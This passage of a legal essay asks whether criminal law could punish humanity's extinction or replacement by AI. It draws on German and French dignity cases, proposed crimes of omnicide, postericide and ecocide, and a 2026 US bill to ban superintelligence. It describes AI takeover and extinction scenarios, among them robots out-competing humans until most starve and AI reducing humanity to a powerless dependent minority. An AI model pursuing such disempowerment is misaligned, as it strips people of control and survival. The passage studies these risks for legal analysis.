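The full German judgment, BVerfG's *Verfassungsgemäßheit des Verbots des Beischlafs zwischen Geschwistern* (2008), explains why the theory of protected interests could not limit Parliament. If a protected interest is whatever a law protects, every criminal law has one, so the idea gives legislators no guidance. If it exists before the law and restricts what Parliament may protect, then professors are overruling elected representatives, which the constitution does not allow. The judges also left open whether a law based solely on moral beliefs would be unconstitutional, because they thought the incest ban had other grounds.

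Winfried Hassemer, the only criminal lawyer among them, dissented. The law banned intercourse between brothers and sisters but no other sexual acts, and did not apply to adopted siblings. He argued that a law meant to protect families would have covered these too. He concluded that its real object was a moral attitude, and that a criminal law cannot directly aim to build or maintain a social consensus about values. The Volokh Conspiracy's *“Right to Respect for … Private and Family Life” Doesn’t Protect Brother-Sister Incest* (2012) notes that the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2012, with no dissents.

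Stuckenberg (2013), in *The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German Rechtsgutslehre*, thinks that the court gave exceptionally poor reasons for keeping the ban but was right to reject the theory. Calling something a legal "good" only reports that somebody has judged it worth protecting, not why. He thinks a democratic parliament is entitled to pass bad and even stupid laws if the constitution permits them. He also notes that the concept began in 1834 as a way of justifying the punishment of immorality, and that it can still have this effect because a legislator can always protect a good more thoroughly. This is a serious worry if the survival of the species is treated as a legal good, because that good would be almost limitless and a government could use it to justify restricting contraception.

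The German incest case gives less support than it seems to for an offence of ending humanity by agreement. Parliament may choose which interests to protect, so it could choose humanity's continued existence. Article 20a of the constitution tells the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind, although it appears to assume that those generations will exist. But the court also held that a law threatening imprisonment must serve to protect other people or the general public. If everyone had agreed to be replaced by AI, it is unclear whom the law would protect. The court accepted the incest ban partly because incest may affect relatives and children. A ban on childlessness would affect everyone's most private decisions, so Parliament could more easily punish officials who organised the end of humanity than couples who took part.

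### The French dwarf-throwing case

If some interests remain protected even when their owner gives them up, universal agreement might not matter. French law recognised such an interest in 1995. Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him, in protective clothing, onto a mattress. These shows came from English-speaking countries, particularly Australia, according to *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (Frydman, 1995), the independent adviser's opinion to the judges. In October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, banned one at the Embassy Club, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another three months later.

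Wackenheim and the company that employed him challenged the first ban and won. An administrative tribunal in Versailles held that even if the show violated human dignity, the mayor could not ban it without a special local reason, and it ordered the town to pay 10,000 francs. The town appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which held in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995) that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may ban a show that violates it even without a special local reason. The court acknowledged that Wackenheim took part freely, for pay and with safety measures in place, but held that this did not make the ban unlawful. Les Carrés Rouge's textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* explains that the meaning of dignity cannot vary from town to town. In 2025 the town held a week of talks on dignity for the ruling's thirtieth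 anniversary, and the programme describes the ruling as the first to make dignity part of public order (Morsang-sur-Orge 2025).

Wackenheim did not feel that the judges had protected him. He complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that there was little work in France for people like him, and that dignity consisted in having a job. The committee rejected his complaint in 2002. He is easy to sympathise with, because the ruling most hurt the people whose dignity it was meant to defend.

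Bioy explains the ruling by distinguishing two kinds of dignity. The dignity of the person is connected with individual personality and freedom of choice. Human dignity is objective, and everyone shares it. Wackenheim could therefore give up his own claims but not something that belonged to everyone. Bioy notes that most commentators saw the ban as a limit on individual freedom but also emphasised the wrong done to humanity.

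### Applying unwaivable dignity to consensual replacement

A prosecutor could argue by analogy with Wackenheim's case that the last generation cannot give up humanity's future, however freely it agrees. But Wackenheim's consent failed because dignity also belonged to other people, who had not agreed, whereas in consensual replacement everyone with a share in human dignity has agreed. The analogy works only if dignity belongs to no one, so that no number of people could waive it. Dignity would then be a value like the one Frick describes, and calling it dignity would add nothing to his argument.

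The cases also differ because Wackenheim's customers treated him as a projectile, at a moment a court could identify, whereas nobody treats a woman as an object by respecting her decision to have no children. Officials might insult human dignity by the way they persuaded people. If schools taught children that human beings were obsolete equipment, for example, that would be a good reason to ban the lessons.

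French law also protects the dignity of people who can no longer complain. Bioy describes how the courts closed an exhibition of preserved corpses because it made money from the dead. The courts relied on an article of the civil code under which respect for the human body does not cease with death. A court can therefore enforce respect for human beings without a living victim. But the corpses had belonged to particular people and could be mistreated, whereas if future people never exist, there is nothing to mistreat.

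The idea that some interests cannot be waived is a stronger objection to people agreeing to become a dependent minority than to people agreeing to die out. John Stuart Mill argued that a man may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future freedom. A generation that voted to permanently hand every decision to AI systems would be doing this to itself and, worse, to its descendants. Those descendants would exist and could object, whereas a generation that agreed to die out would leave no descendants.

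The dwarf-throwing ruling also has limits as a precedent for criminal law, because it concerned a mayor's ban on a show and nobody was imprisoned for attending one. A state that jailed people for giving up their own dignity would have to explain why prison harmed their dignity less than the act it punished.

Even a perfectly drafted offence would never apply if everyone agreed to humanity's replacement by AI, because the same people could first repeal the law and replace any constitution that entrenched it. Prosecutors could use the law only while somebody still disagreed, and that person would risk living out her life in a dying society she had not chosen.

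## Proposed crimes of destroying or endangering all humanity

Existing law would give limited help to people who objected to humanity's replacement by AI. The Rome Statute punishes people who knowingly take part in an organised attack on civilians, and the French offences concern embryos. Some writers have therefore proposed the new crimes of omnicide, for people who set out to destroy humanity, and postericide, for people who endanger it. Campaigners have also proposed ecocide, a crime of devastating the environment, which would be a precedent for protecting something other than human beings.

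### Omnicide

The philosopher Émile Torres has argued that international criminal law should include omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, and that states should adopt a special convention on it. Torres holds that omnicide is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity.

The Rome Statute's definitions, discussed earlier, support this, since someone who wants everybody dead does not single out a group, and a lone killer has no state or organisation backing him. Torres thinks a convention is urgent because new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could let many states and private actors each cause human extinction on their own.

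An omnicide convention could add to the laws against murder that every country already has. Murder was a crime everywhere in 1948, when states adopted the Genocide Convention, but that convention also obliged them to prevent genocide and to punish conspiracy to commit it, even if nobody died. The Rome Statute has no general crime of conspiracy, and it covers an attempt only after someone has taken a substantial step. If an omnicide convention followed the genocide model, police could arrest people who had agreed to release a pathogen but had not yet made one.

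Requiring intent makes the crime narrow. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use "omnicide" more broadly than Torres does, for any event that kills all or almost all human beings. They sort omnicides involving AI by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

In their unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the workforce, the market and the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. Nobody meant to kill humanity, so nobody would be guilty of omnicide in Torres's sense.

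The scenario about states is less clear. In it, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate when an enemy crosses certain lines, the retaliation escalates, and the war kills almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional by analogy with transferred intent, the doctrine under which a man who shoots at his brother and kills a passer-by is guilty of murder. The doctrine works for murder because the man intended to kill a person and did, but it doesn't work for a crime whose definition includes a larger aim. A general who meant to kill enemy soldiers did not mean to destroy humanity, just as someone who tries to poison one member of a national group and accidentally poisons the whole group has not committed genocide.

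That leaves people who want everyone dead. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a culture in which players compete to commit the worst atrocities in simulated worlds, and some come to think that humanity deserves to die for its past genocides. Such people are rare, and the threat of prison would probably not deter them. But a law against conspiracy might let the police find them in time.

It is also unclear whether omnicide would cover extinction without killing. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates, and apologise in case this is a moral failing. Torres's phrase, "the destruction of humanity", could be read either way. If destruction requires killing, a government that sterilised everyone would not commit omnicide. If it doesn't, the organisers of a consensual replacement would more clearly have the necessary intent than any general in a drone war.

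### Why the law would have to punish the danger

As the section on the Rome Statute explained, a court could try people only for failed attempts to kill everyone. But the law of attempts normally covers only people who intended the result. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has not attempted murder, however little he cared about the children. Likewise, someone who recklessly risks human extinction without causing it has not attempted it. Prosecuting him would require an endangerment offence, which is complete once the danger exists.

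The penalty for creating the danger must also provide all the deterrence. A murderer may fear a trial after his victim's death, but if everyone died, no one would be left to hold one. Ordinary law usually punishes a drunk driver much more severely if he kills someone than if he gets home safely, but a higher sentence for causing extinction could never be imposed.

This reasoning applies mainly to replacement by killing. If an infection sterilised everyone, there would still be courts to try whoever released it, and prisons to hold them, for several decades. In the dependent minority case, people might survive for centuries but lose the power to try anyone.

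Another approach is to put duties on governments. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of extinction from AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, meaning roughly that uncertainty about a grave danger does not excuse inaction. They also infer from the human right to life that states must regulate AI before anything goes wrong.

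Precaution suits regulators better than criminal courts. A regulator can refuse a licence because a product might be dangerous, but a court must acquit a defendant if there is reasonable doubt about their guilt. However, the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe falls on states, so no individual would be liable if a government ignored it.

### Postericide

McKinnon's *Endangering Humanity* (2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". According to the abstract, the conduct must also be systematic. McKinnon expects that in practice only group agents, such as states and multinational companies, could commit the crime, so international courts would have to decide which individuals were responsible for the group's conduct, as they already do for other crimes.

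She illustrates her idea with two imaginary climate cases. In one, a narcissistic American president who believes that climate change is a hoax withdraws from the Paris Agreement. China follows, the agreement becomes ineffective, and later generations live in a world that is 7°C warmer. In the other, a fossil-fuel company develops a way to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and governments rely on it to buy time. Fifty years later the company collapses in a financial crash, the cooling stops, and temperatures rise rapidly. She doesn't claim to have shown who would be guilty in either case.

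Population size alone doesn't determine whether humanity is near extinction. Human beings may have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000 at one time in the past, yet they lasted for millennia. If a particle accelerator were going to create a black hole tomorrow, all 8 billion people would be close to extinction today. McKinnon concludes that near extinction depends on whether an *extinction mechanism* is operating, meaning a process that can quickly deplete the world's population or kill everyone in a short time. Someone commits the physical part of the crime by creating such a mechanism or making an existing one worse.

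To convict someone of postericide, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant's own act was dangerous. McKinnon compares the crime to drunk driving. Legislators set the blood alcohol limit by looking at how often drivers at different levels kill people and deciding how much risk is acceptable. A man who drives home on an empty road at twice the limit is guilty even if he was in no danger of hitting anyone, because his act belongs to a dangerous type.

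The comparison with drunk driving is helpful but limited. Drunk driving has a measurable legal limit because many thousands of drunk drivers have killed people. There are no statistics on human extinction, so legislators would have to decide from theory alone which types of conduct create extinction mechanisms.

The mental element is intention or recklessness. Following Duff, McKinnon says that people who act in order to impose an impermissible danger attack their victims, while reckless people endanger them. Reckless people know that the danger is impermissible and that there are reasons not to impose it, but they impose it anyway. Including recklessness is the biggest difference from the Rome Statute, under which it is not normally enough.

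Her claim that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment is slightly too strong. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive damage to civilians or the natural environment, whether or not the damage occurs. But because the crime requires that knowledge, it is not a precedent for punishing recklessness.

### Why McKinnon protects security and not survival

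McKinnon does not base the crime on protecting humanity's survival, although its name might suggest that and the argument looks simple. Endangering humanity might be bad because it can cause extinction, just as smoking is bad because it can cause lung cancer. But one would then have to explain why extinction is bad. She considers several explanations, including that humanity has final value, that extinction would cut off future knowledge and experience, as Parfit thought, and that our present activities depend on there being people after us, as Scheffler thought. She allows that some of these may be true, but thinks international criminal law does not exist to protect beauty, the progress of knowledge or the conditions for valuing things.

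McKinnon rests the crime on human security instead. On a thin conception, people are secure if nobody threatens their lives or bodies. The United Nations' Human Development Report of 1994 used a thicker conception with seven parts, including food, health, the environment, community and politics. Security also concerns the future, since being safe from violence today does people little good unless they can expect to be safe on most days to come. An extinction mechanism therefore does damage both by depriving people of basic goods now and by making it likely that the deprivation will continue. She infers that institutions that protect security must also take account of people who are not yet born.

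This gives postericide victims of a familiar kind, which a proposal for a new international crime probably needs. But security has no special connection with extinction. A climatic disaster that destroyed every government and left 3 billion people hungry and at the mercy of armed gangs would ruin the security of far more people than a disaster with 5,000 survivors. McKinnon acknowledges that a tyrannical world government or desperate inequality could also damage security worldwide. She replies that the right to life explains what is wrong with causing death by drunk driving, medical negligence and careless shooting, and nobody thinks this prevents the law from treating them as separate offences.

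That is a fair answer, but it means that postericide would single out near extinction because it is one of the worst things that can happen to people's security, and that the continuation of humanity would not matter in itself.

### The voluntary extinction example

McKinnon tests her view on a case that resembles consensual replacement, but without AI. She imagines that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group that encourages people to stop having children, persuades most of humanity. Within a hundred years, humanity is near extinction, and only a few pockets of people still have children.

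The example is a problem for anyone who thinks each person holds a basic right to security against every other person. If that is so, people who end their society by having no children violate the rights of those who do have them. They would have a duty to have children, which conflicts with the liberty to have none. They would also seem to owe this duty to themselves, because they damage their own security by growing old in a collapsing society, and even fewer philosophers believe in duties to oneself.

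To avoid these conclusions, McKinnon borrows from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron the idea that security is a public good, like clean air. People benefit when someone reduces threats in general, without protecting each person separately. A society can then lose its security through many choices, none of which violates anyone's rights. She thinks the same is true of the climate. Ordinary people who drive to work help cause a dangerous change, but their conduct is not wrongful. She reserves the crime for agents with much more influence, such as presidents and multinational companies.

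Couples in a consensual replacement would therefore be innocent. Their claim to innocence is even stronger than that of the people in her example, because no dissenting groups suffer from their choice.

The officials or companies that organised the replacement, by contrast, seem to be guilty on the wording alone, because they have great influence, act systematically and intend humanity to end. In McKinnon's example, the mechanism of near extinction is people's uncoerced choices to have no children, so a campaign encouraging those choices might count as creating such a mechanism. But if the campaign took a thousand years to work, it would be hard to say that it was depleting the population quickly.

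The organisers' best defence is that they have not damaged anyone's security. In the voluntary extinction example, old people have nobody to grow their food or nurse them. If AI systems did this work reliably until the last person died, the last generation might be more secure than any before it. In that case, ending humanity would not be a crime. A prosecutor could answer that security is partly political, and that people who depend on machines for everything are secure only as long as the machines keep supporting them. That answer would no longer apply if the last generation kept control of the machines.

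McKinnon also describes a case very like the dependent minority, though for a different purpose. She says the universe could contain very few human beings without the species being near extinction, for example if a benign AI managed an artificial environment and ensured that people kept reproducing. Reducing humanity to a few hundred thousand well-kept people would therefore not be postericide if the reduction involved no extinction mechanism. It would still damage their security if they had no political power, but that harm would fall under some other heading, as it would with the tyrannical world government.

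### May's objection and McKinnon's doubts

Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity would exclude postericide, because it requires perpetrators to choose their victims for belonging to some smaller group, and conduct that endangers everyone doesn't select victims that way. May allows that there could be exceptions, and gives the bombing of Hiroshima as an example.

McKinnon replies that this requirement is the weak part of May's theory. May thinks attacking people for their ethnicity denies their individuality because it reduces them to a group they did not choose. But nobody would choose to have their basic rights violated, so every such violation puts its victim in a group she did not choose, the group of victims. If so, all serious violations deny individuality, and May's requirement excludes none of them.

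This reply is a little hasty, because May could answer that a victim of ordinary robbery joins the group of victims because of the robbery, whereas the victim of a massacre was attacked because she already belonged to a group. That difference is real, but it does not explain why endangering 8 billion people indiscriminately should concern the world less than persecuting some of them. McKinnon has the stronger argument on that point, and she prefers Altman and Wellman's view, which does not depend on harm to humanity.

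She also draws on Duff's idea that offenders must answer to a community. On one reading, people who endanger humanity answer to future people, as fellow members of the human political community. On another, they answer to people alive now, who owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for their successors. Duff, however, doubts that humanity is a political community.

McKinnon acknowledges that she hasn't worked out what excuses a defendant could offer, what the punishment should be, how a group can commit the crime, or how to count separate dangers. She also thinks that even if the crime is justified in principle, creating it might do harm in practice. Such an ambitious offence might weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile. Rich and powerful people might also go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, making extinction more likely than it would have been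 without the law.

The governments with the most power to create the crime would also be among the first suspects. Maintaining thousands of nuclear warheads is systematic and deliberate, and might well count as recklessly sustaining an extinction mechanism. The countries that have warheads prevented the Rome Statute from banning nuclear weapons by name, and would be unlikely to vote for a law that might make their own generals criminals.

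### Ecocide

Omnicide and postericide would protect human beings, while ecocide would protect the environment. In June 2021, a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a definition of ecocide for the Rome Statute. It covers unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term. This is an endangerment offence because the damage need not occur.

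Current law mostly protects the environment for the sake of people or through rules on the conduct of war. In ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, the legal scholar Killean argues that a separate crime of ecocide would let the law define environmental harm without reference to its effects on people. Another issue in the debate is legality, the principle that nobody may be punished for an act that was not a crime when it was committed. International environmental law often leaves each country to balance its economic and environmental needs, so it contains few clear prohibitions. A list of forbidden acts would make a crime clearer but might leave out harms that nobody has yet foreseen, a problem that would also affect any crime concerning AI.

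In September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute. If the member states cannot reach consensus, adoption requires a two-thirds majority, and an amendment to the list of crimes takes effect only for members that accept it. The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are, do not belong to the International Criminal Court. Any AI offence added in the same way would face the same obstacles. A few countries have passed their own ecocide laws. France created an offence of ecocide in its 2021 climate law, but classed it as a *délit*, which is less serious than a *crime*. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, compared with thirty for cloning a child.

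If international law recognised ecocide, it would be harder to argue that a crime must have a human victim. Supporters of a law to protect the human species could argue that if a coral reef deserves protection, so does humanity. The panel's definition of ecocide counts damage as widespread if an entire species suffers it. But the definition mentions large numbers of human beings separately, so the panel was probably not thinking of humanity when it wrote "species".

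Ecocide is a less useful precedent than this suggests. Under the panel's definition, lawful acts are wanton only if the expected damage is clearly excessive compared with the social and economic benefits, so human interests can outweigh harm to the environment. Valuing nature apart from people can also support an argument for human extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, wants people to die out for the sake of the rest of life on earth. A law could value nature for its own sake without endorsing that view, but it would not explain why the end of humanity would be bad.

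### A developer that publishes its own estimate

Suppose the directors in the earlier example, who see a one-in-ten chance that their AI system will kill everyone, publish that estimate in a report before they switch the system on. Similar estimates already exist. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk has given a figure of around 20 per cent. These are personal opinions, and not all are estimates of extinction, since people who talk about "doom" may mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

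The proposed crimes would treat the company's directors differently:

| Offence | Would the directors be guilty? |
| --- | --- |
| Extermination, under the Rome Statute | No, because they did not think the deaths would occur |
| Omnicide, in Torres's sense | No, because they did not intend to destroy humanity |
| Ecocide, as the 2021 panel defined it | Only if severe environmental damage was also substantially likely |
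| Postericide | Perhaps, if they were reckless |

Recklessness requires that the directors knew of the risk and that taking it was unjustified. A surgeon who performs an operation that kills one patient in ten also knows the risk, but she isn't reckless if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to the operation.

The published report seems to establish that the directors knew of the risk, even if they say that its figure is worthless. They could cite Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern AI. He has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yet a man who fires a gun into a dark wood knows that he may hit someone, even if he cannot say how likely it is. McKinnon similarly argues that we can know that some conduct makes an outcome more likely without knowing by how much.

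The directors' better argument is that a court must find that the danger was real. A man who puts sugar in his wife's tea, wrongly believing it might be poison, shows disregard for her life but doesn't endanger her. The report proves what the directors believed about their system, but it is much weaker evidence of what the system could do.

McKinnon adopts Henry Shue's view that we should ignore precise probabilities if the possible loss is massive, the cost of preventing it is not excessive, and its likelihood passes a threshold. The likelihood passes only if we understand well how the loss would occur and the conditions for it are accumulating. Shue was writing about climate change, whose mechanism scientists understand, but McKinnon puts AI among dangers for which we have much less evidence or reliable theory. Her standard therefore seems easier to apply to someone who heats the planet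 by 7°C than to someone who builds an AI system that might kill everyone, even if the AI system is more dangerous.

A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which the directors would struggle to justify by pointing to benefits such as cures for diseases. About 60 million people die each year, so even an AI system that prevented every death would need more than thirteen years to save as many. If waiting a year would lower the risk by just one percentage point, it would avoid 80 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that the system might have prevented in that year. The case for waiting is much weaker if it would not make the system safer. Unlike the surgeon, the directors also did not ask the people whose lives they were risking.

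The directors could also say that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the system first. Suppose they put the risk from their own system at 10 per cent and the risk from their rival's at 20 per cent. If one of the two is certain to go first, going ahead would halve the danger by their estimates. A similar question came up in Erdemović's appeal, where Judge Antonio Cassese dissented from the ruling on duress because he thought a court might excuse a soldier who obeyed under threat of death if his refusal would have saved nobody. The directors, however, risk losing market share rather than their lives.

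The rival's directors may just as sincerely believe that theirs is the safer company, in which case both companies go ahead and feel justified. A law that bound both would remove this excuse, because neither would have to fear that the other would continue. The argument about rivals is therefore a good reason to have a law, unless the rival is in a country where the law does not apply. In that case, a conviction might punish directors who really had made the world safer.

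A recklessness standard would also discourage honesty about risk. An executive who agreed with Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher who according to Axios considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, could build the same system as a worried executive without being reckless. Because the law would punish only the worried executive, companies would soon learn not to publish risk estimates, or not to make them, which is the concealment that McKinnon feared.

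One solution is to ignore what the developer believed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intention or negligence, for developers whose AI agents create systemic risks to society. These are large-scale risks that may be irreversible and can spread through entire economies. The paper compares these risks to chemical pollution, for which the United Kingdom already has strict liability, and suggests they are serious enough to count as wrongs against the state as a whole.

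Strict liability would remove the incentive to remain ignorant. One counterargument is that researchers are already trying to meet safety thresholds. A more basic problem is that convicting someone without fault seems less fair the more serious the crime is. Courts can fine a factory for a leak that nobody could have prevented, but few people would want them to imprison its manager for twenty years.

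### Bills and treaties on superintelligence

Following the drunk-driving model, a law could also avoid arguments about the developer's state of mind by banning the building of a dangerous type of system. An American bill of 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, saying it would stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, introduced it on 23 September.

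*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the United States government. The press release for the bill's introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead defines it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or is able to "destroy or disempower humanity". The difference could matter a great deal in court, because a system that matches people at many tasks is much easier to build than one that surpasses them at most tasks.

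Under the bill, individuals would face up to twenty years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies if they "recklessly violate" the law. The bill was still in committee when the article was published.

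Recklessness would have a smaller role under this ban than in postericide. Prosecutors would need to show that a defendant was reckless about breaking the ban, but not how likely extinction was. A developer who was sure that superintelligence would be harmless could be as guilty as one who thought humanity had a 50% chance of surviving it. A drawback is that the ban would also cover systems that were in fact safe, just as drink-driving limits apply on empty roads. Legislators would again have to set the limit without statistics.

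The bill's sponsors name several interests. Their summary says the new department would safeguard the public, and in the press release they promise to "protect humanity". Casar has also spoken of the security, freedom and lives of Americans. None of these phrases refers to the human species as a lineage. The word "disempower" is more unusual, because it makes loss of control a harm in itself, alongside humanity's destruction. The ban would cover a company that built AI systems able to reduce humanity to a comfortable, dependent minority. The Rome Statute lists no act for that loss, and McKinnon's definition would probably not cover it.

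The ban would also apply to a consensual replacement, at least until people repealed it. AI systems able to take humanity's place would almost certainly meet the ban's definition, so building them would be a crime even if everyone had asked for successors. Ending humanity would not itself be an offence under this law.

The sponsors also want American policy to favour agreements that would prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft agreement of this kind. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed without the risk of extinction and other catastrophes. The agreement would apply to states, so each government would have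 to decide how to punish its own citizens for breaking the limits.
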